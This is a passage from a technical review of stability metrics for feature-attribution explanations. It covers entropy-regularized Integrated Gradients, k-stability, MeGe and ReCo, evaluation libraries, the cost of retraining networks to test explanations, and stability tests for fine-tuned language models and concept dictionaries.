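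### Much more stable, with the same fidelity

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, present an attribution method whose stability is adjustable. It follows a path from a black image to the actual one, as Integrated Gradients does, and divides each change in the output among the pixels. If the output changes by $\delta f^{(k)}$ at step $k$ and pixel $i$ has the gradient $g_i^{(k)}$ there, the score of the pixel is

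$$\phi_i = \sum_{k} w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp\big((g_i^{(k)})^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((g_j^{(k)})^2/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. For two pixels with squared gradients of 4 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at $\tau = 3$, and 0.51 and 0.49 at $\tau = 100$. At a very high temperature, all pixels get nearly the same score, so the map is very stable but useless for showing which pixels matter.

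On six ImageNet networks, Myana and colleagues report that their method was on average about 55 times more stable under small input changes than the next-best method. Its average lead on fidelity was 0.44 per cent. For the ResNet-101 in their tests, the closest competitor on max-sensitivity was IDGI, another variant of Integrated Gradients, which weights pixels by their squared gradients directly:

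| Measure on ResNet-101 | New method | IDGI | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.000086 | 0.0100 | 0.6872 |
| Relative input stability (lower is better) | 1.07 | 18.65 | 30.30 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.489 | 0.492 | 0.395 |

The insertion score measures fidelity by revealing pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the network's confidence rises. Compared with IDGI, max-sensitivity improved by a factor of 116, while the insertion score barely changed. This is good evidence that a very large gain in input stability need not improve fidelity.

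The size of the stability gain also depends on the measure. Compared with Integrated Gradients, the new method is about 8,000 times better on max-sensitivity but only 28 times better on relative input stability, which corrects for how large the map's scores are. The weights at each step add up to 1, and spreading them over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image makes every score tiny, so the maps can differ only by small amounts. Integrated Gradients had the worst max-sensitivity of the six methods on every ImageNet network in these tests, but it ranked first on that metric in LATEC. The two studies compare it with different methods and also scale the maps differently.

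As the temperature rose, fidelity peaked at about 3 and then declined as the maps lost detail. Stability improved greatly up to about the same temperature and then levelled off, while a separate measure of noise in the maps kept improving. Choosing the temperature by the noise measure alone would produce an almost uniform map. Myana and colleagues warn that less noise and more stability do not guarantee a faithful explanation, and recommend using such measures together with fidelity and localization.

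They do not retrain the networks in their experiments. Suppose that a retrained network has squared gradients of 1 and 4 for the two pixels, the reverse of the original. The Euclidean distance between the two weight vectors is 0.65 at $\tau = 3$ and 0.02 at $\tau = 100$, yet the two networks rank the pixels in opposite orders at both temperatures. A high temperature would therefore make the method look stable under retraining when stability is measured by Euclidean distance, even though the networks' rankings agree no better.

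### Rankings that stay distinct from run to run

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how many places of a feature ranking a user can trust when the attribution method involves random sampling. They keep the model fixed, run the method 50 times on the same input and estimate a distribution of scores for each feature. Two features are well separated if their distributions $p$ and $q$ hardly overlap:

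$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The k-stability of an explanation is the largest number $k$ such that the top $k$ features are all separated by at least a threshold distance, normally 0.9. For two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a distance of 0.9 means the average scores are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

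Conti and colleagues compared SHAP, LIME, DiCE and random scores on 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. DiCE looks for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. With a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, SHAP's k-stability was at least as high as LIME's for every input on two datasets, for 96 per cent of inputs on the third and for 74 per cent on the fourth. Random scores did worst overall.

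SHAP's scores on the first two datasets were almost identical in every run. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP's top three features often changed on a rerun, but they drew new background rows each time. Conti and colleagues appear to have kept the background fixed, which removes one of the main sources of variation. The finding that SHAP is stable therefore applies to a particular set-up.

As with MeGe, a method that ignores the model can get the highest possible score. Conti and colleagues give the example of one that always returns the same arbitrary but distinct numbers. But an accurate method gets a low score if two features really are almost equally important, because even slight random variation makes their distributions overlap. Conti and colleagues therefore treat k-stability as a measure of how reliable a ranking is, to be combined with other metrics.

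The calculation could use 50 retrained networks instead of 50 reruns to test which features keep their place from one network to the next. It should then also count how often one feature outranks another, because the distance only measures overlap, and two distributions can be fully separated without having a consistent order. In the headlight example, the left headlight has a weight of 0.8 in network A and 0.1 in network B, while another patch has 0.5 in both. If half of the retrained networks are like A and half like B, the distributions never overlap and the distance is 1, but the headlight outranks the other patch in only half of the networks. Retraining can split a feature's scores into two separate clusters like this, which rarely happens with reruns on one network.

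## Use in software, reviews and larger models

There is little sign that anyone outside the original research group uses MeGe or ReCo. Of the four evaluation libraries below, only the group's own lists them, and a recent review of 362 papers on such metrics does not cite them. One likely reason is that both scores require several trained networks, which take a lot of compute to produce. Training even a second large language model from scratch is usually impractical, so researchers retrain only part of the model.

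### Evaluation libraries

*Xplique A Deep Learning Explainability Toolbox* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) presents Xplique, the DEEL project's library of attribution methods, other kinds of explanation, and metrics. All four people who wrote the MeGe and ReCo paper also co-wrote this one, so the presence of their work in Xplique isn't independent adoption. The Xplique paper mentions "several common metrics" without naming any, and cites the MeGe and ReCo paper only in a list of works that raise doubts about attribution methods.

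It is unclear whether Xplique contains ReCo. The download page for version 1.4.0, *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2*, lists both MeGe and ReCo for TensorFlow and PyTorch models, and doesn't mark either as unfinished. The documentation lists only MeGe, which was already listed for version 1.0.1 but still had no explanation as of March 2026. Anyone who wants to use either score has to read the source code to find out which distance and formula it uses.

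MeGe also fits poorly into Xplique's design. The library's metrics share an interface that takes one model, a set of inputs and the classes to explain, but MeGe needs several networks and a record of which images each one trained on. The only metric listed under stability, AverageStability, perturbs the input of a single network.

Other libraries also test stability with one trained network. *Quantus* (2022) offers more than 30 metrics and counts only two in Captum, a widely used library for PyTorch models, one for faithfulness and one for robustness. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists eight robustness metrics. Seven, including max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate, measure how the map changes with the input. The eighth, Consistency, checks whether inputs with the same map get the same predicted class and is unrelated to ReCo. The documentation of BEExAI, another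 evaluation library, also describes robustness in terms of small perturbations of the input.

A user can still calculate MeGe without a library that implements it. Any attribution library can produce the maps, and the remaining steps are a rank correlation, an average and a short formula.

### Where reviews place these metrics

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 papers that propose metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. These groups concern stability or retraining:

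| Group | What changes | What the metrics compare | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood Continuity | The input, slightly | Explanations | 19 |
| Adversarial Input Resilience | The input, through a deliberate attack | Explanations or predictions | 10 |
| Setup Consistency | Only the method's random draws | Explanations | 11 |
| Model-Agnostic Explanation Consistency | The model | Explanations, or whether one holds for another model | 4 |
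| Adversarial Model Resilience | The weights, through a deliberate attack | Explanations | 4 |
| Retrained Model Evaluation | The features in the training data | Accuracy | 10 |
| Normalized Movement Rate | The features in the training data | Ranks of the remaining features | 2 |

Two groups, with 29 papers in total, cover input stability. The Model-Agnostic Explanation Consistency group, which is closest to MeGe, has four papers. Only one, by Fan and colleagues, directly compares different models' explanations of the same input. Nguyen and colleagues check whether the features highlighted for one model also matter to a second model. The other two papers are about counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change the prediction.

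Dembinsky and colleagues doubt that agreement between models is a sign of quality, because different architectures may learn different but equally valid reasons. This objection is weaker against MeGe, whose networks share an architecture, but it still applies when the data contain redundant features, as in the example of the two headlights.

Retrained Model Evaluation sounds similar to MeGe but measures something different. Its best-known test is ROAR (Remove and Retrain), by Hooker and colleagues. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images, trains a new network on what is left and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall counts in the attribution method's favour. If a network uses only the left headlight and the map correctly shows this, ROAR removes that headlight, but the new network can learn to use the right one instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the correct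 map gets a poor score.

The Normalized Movement Rate compares explanations after retraining. Salih and colleagues remove the most important feature, retrain the model and measure how far the remaining features move in the ranking. This tests whether redundant features replace each other, whereas MeGe keeps all the features and removes training examples.

The review's reference list contains neither the paper on MeGe and ReCo nor the preprints. The omission was probably unintentional. Dembinsky and colleagues searched mainly for surveys and then followed their references backwards, which can easily miss a metric that earlier surveys hadn't covered, and neither MeGe nor ReCo is among the four metrics they describe as considered and rejected. They count papers that propose a metric or a variant of it, so their numbers don't show how often anyone uses the metric.

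Dembinsky and colleagues recommend metrics that intervene in the model more for researchers comparing explanation methods than for practitioners with a fixed application. For example, MeGe scores the five networks from cross-training. A company would normally then train a final network on all its data for its customers to use, and the MeGe score does not describe that network.

### The cost of full retraining

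Each of the five networks trains on 80 per cent of the data, so training all five takes about as much computation as training four on the full dataset, if the number of passes through the data stays the same.

The cost of the maps depends heavily on the attribution method. For $N$ images, $k$ networks and $p$ passes through the network per map, the total is $N \times k \times p$ passes. A Saliency map takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass costs roughly as much as the forward pass, because a map needs derivatives for the pixels but not for the weights. For 10,000 images and five networks, this gives:

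| Method | Work per map | Total, in forward passes | Time at 2,000 passes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 gradient | 100,000 | 50 seconds |
| SmoothGrad | 60 gradients | 6 million | 50 minutes |
| RISE | 4,000 forward passes | 200 million | 28 hours |

RISE therefore needs about 2,000 times as much computation as one gradient per image and network.

On a small dataset, the RISE maps can take more computation than training the networks. Fifty ImageNet classes contain about 64,000 photographs, so each of the five networks trains on about 51,000. Suppose that training goes through the data 90 times, and that each photograph takes as much computation as about three forward passes each time, because training also needs derivatives for the weights. Training the five networks then takes as much computation as about 70 million forward passes, roughly a third of what the RISE maps take.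 With all 1,000 classes, training takes 20 times as much computation, and the same number of RISE maps adds only about 14 per cent.

MeGe has one advantage over ROAR here, because it can use the same five networks to test every attribution method. ROAR has to train separate networks for each method, since each one removes different pixels. Testing seven methods at five levels of removal with ROAR takes 35 trainings, even without repetitions.

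The easiest way to reduce computation is to use fewer images. If the average distance per photograph has a standard deviation of 0.15, a random sample of 1,000 photographs gives the overall average with a standard error of about 0.005. This reduces the RISE maps to 20 million forward passes. Using fewer networks would be unwise. In the earlier example from Bogaert and colleagues, using five networks instead of 100 would widen the confidence interval from 0.67–0.73 to about 0.54–0.81. More images cannot remove this uncertainty, because it comes from differences between the trained networks.

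### Fine-tuning the same base model

Most language models in practical use start from a base model pre-trained on a large body of text. A developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset for a particular task. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes far less computation than repeating the pre-training as well.

Bogaert and colleagues trained 200 newspaper classifiers based on CamemBERT. Each network made two passes over 8,000 texts, so the 200 networks processed 3.2 million texts in total, counting repeats. In each run, the seed set the starting weights of any new layers, the order of the texts and the units that dropout switched off.

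To check that the networks they kept were about equally accurate, they took the best and worst accuracies $a$ and $b$ on $t$ test texts and calculated

$$z = \frac{|a - b|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/t}}, \qquad p = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

and treated the networks as equivalent if $z$ was at most 1.96. With 1,000 test texts and accuracies around 90 per cent, this allows a difference of about 1.9 percentage points. Bogaert and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison of four kinds of explanation used only two seeds and did not check whether the networks were equivalent.

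This design does not test the effect of pre-training. All 200 networks started from the same copy of CamemBERT, so they share whatever it learned, including any misleading associations. If the base model already links a certain phrase with opinion pieces, every fine-tuned network may rely on that phrase. Their explanations would then agree, even if a base model trained from another seed would have led to different ones. The networks also share nearly all their starting weights, so the design may leave out what Apicella and colleagues found to be the largest source of variation on tabular data.

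Varying only the seed also leaves the effect of the fine-tuning data untested. To test it, a researcher could split the 8,000 texts into five folds and fine-tune the base model five times, leaving out a different fold each time. But the base model's pre-training data may have included the held-out texts without their labels, in which case they would not be entirely new to any of the networks.

### Retraining even less

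Freezing the base model and training only the classification part on top of it takes even less computation. In the standard version of CamemBERT, this part has less than 1 per cent of the weights. Bogaert and colleagues found that the maps were more stable with this design, which is to be expected when so few weights are retrained. Their result is therefore little evidence of how the maps would change if the base model changed as well.

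Some stability tests need little or no retraining. In one paper from the review, Jiang and colleagues avoid retraining by making small changes to a model's weights and counting how many counterfactuals still work for all the altered models. However, these models all stay close to the original, while a network trained from another seed can end up with very different weights and use different evidence.

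Nguyen and colleagues' approach needs only one additional model. If the first model's map highlights a car's left headlight, a researcher can black it out and see whether the second model's output also drops. This avoids computing a second map, which is useful with a slow method such as RISE. But a single additional model can't show how much maps vary across many trainings, and the test may miss features that only the second model uses.

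### Retraining the explanation instead of the model

Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, applies retraining stability to concepts. A concept is a direction in a model's internal activations that ideally corresponds to something people can name, such as "sports" or "negation". A separate concept model learns a dictionary of these directions from the activations. According to Interpreto's *Concept Explanation Metrics*, the concepts should stay the same across seeds and data splits, and the library's Stability metric compares the dictionaries.

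The comparison cannot simply go down the two lists, because the order of the concepts in a dictionary is arbitrary. One common solution is to pair the concepts in whatever way gives the highest average cosine similarity. For two dictionaries with $c$ concepts each, $d_1, \dots, d_c$ and $d'_1, \dots, d'_c$, this is

$$\text{similarity} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

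where $\pi$ runs over all possible pairings. Suppose that the first dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second contains (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). In the listed order, the cosine similarities are 0 and 0.6, which average 0.3. With the best pairing they are 0.8 and 1, which average 0.9.

Training several dictionaries takes little compute because the language model can stay fixed. A researcher can run it once on a set of texts, store the activations and train every dictionary on them. Comparing the dictionaries then shows how reliably the method finds the same concepts in one model, but not whether a newly trained language model would have the same concepts. The comparison is therefore closer to a test of rerun stability than of retraining stability.

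Testing that would also require a different comparison, because individual units generally have different roles in a newly trained model, so the same direction can represent something else. Attribution maps can be compared directly across networks, since they all score the same pixels or words.
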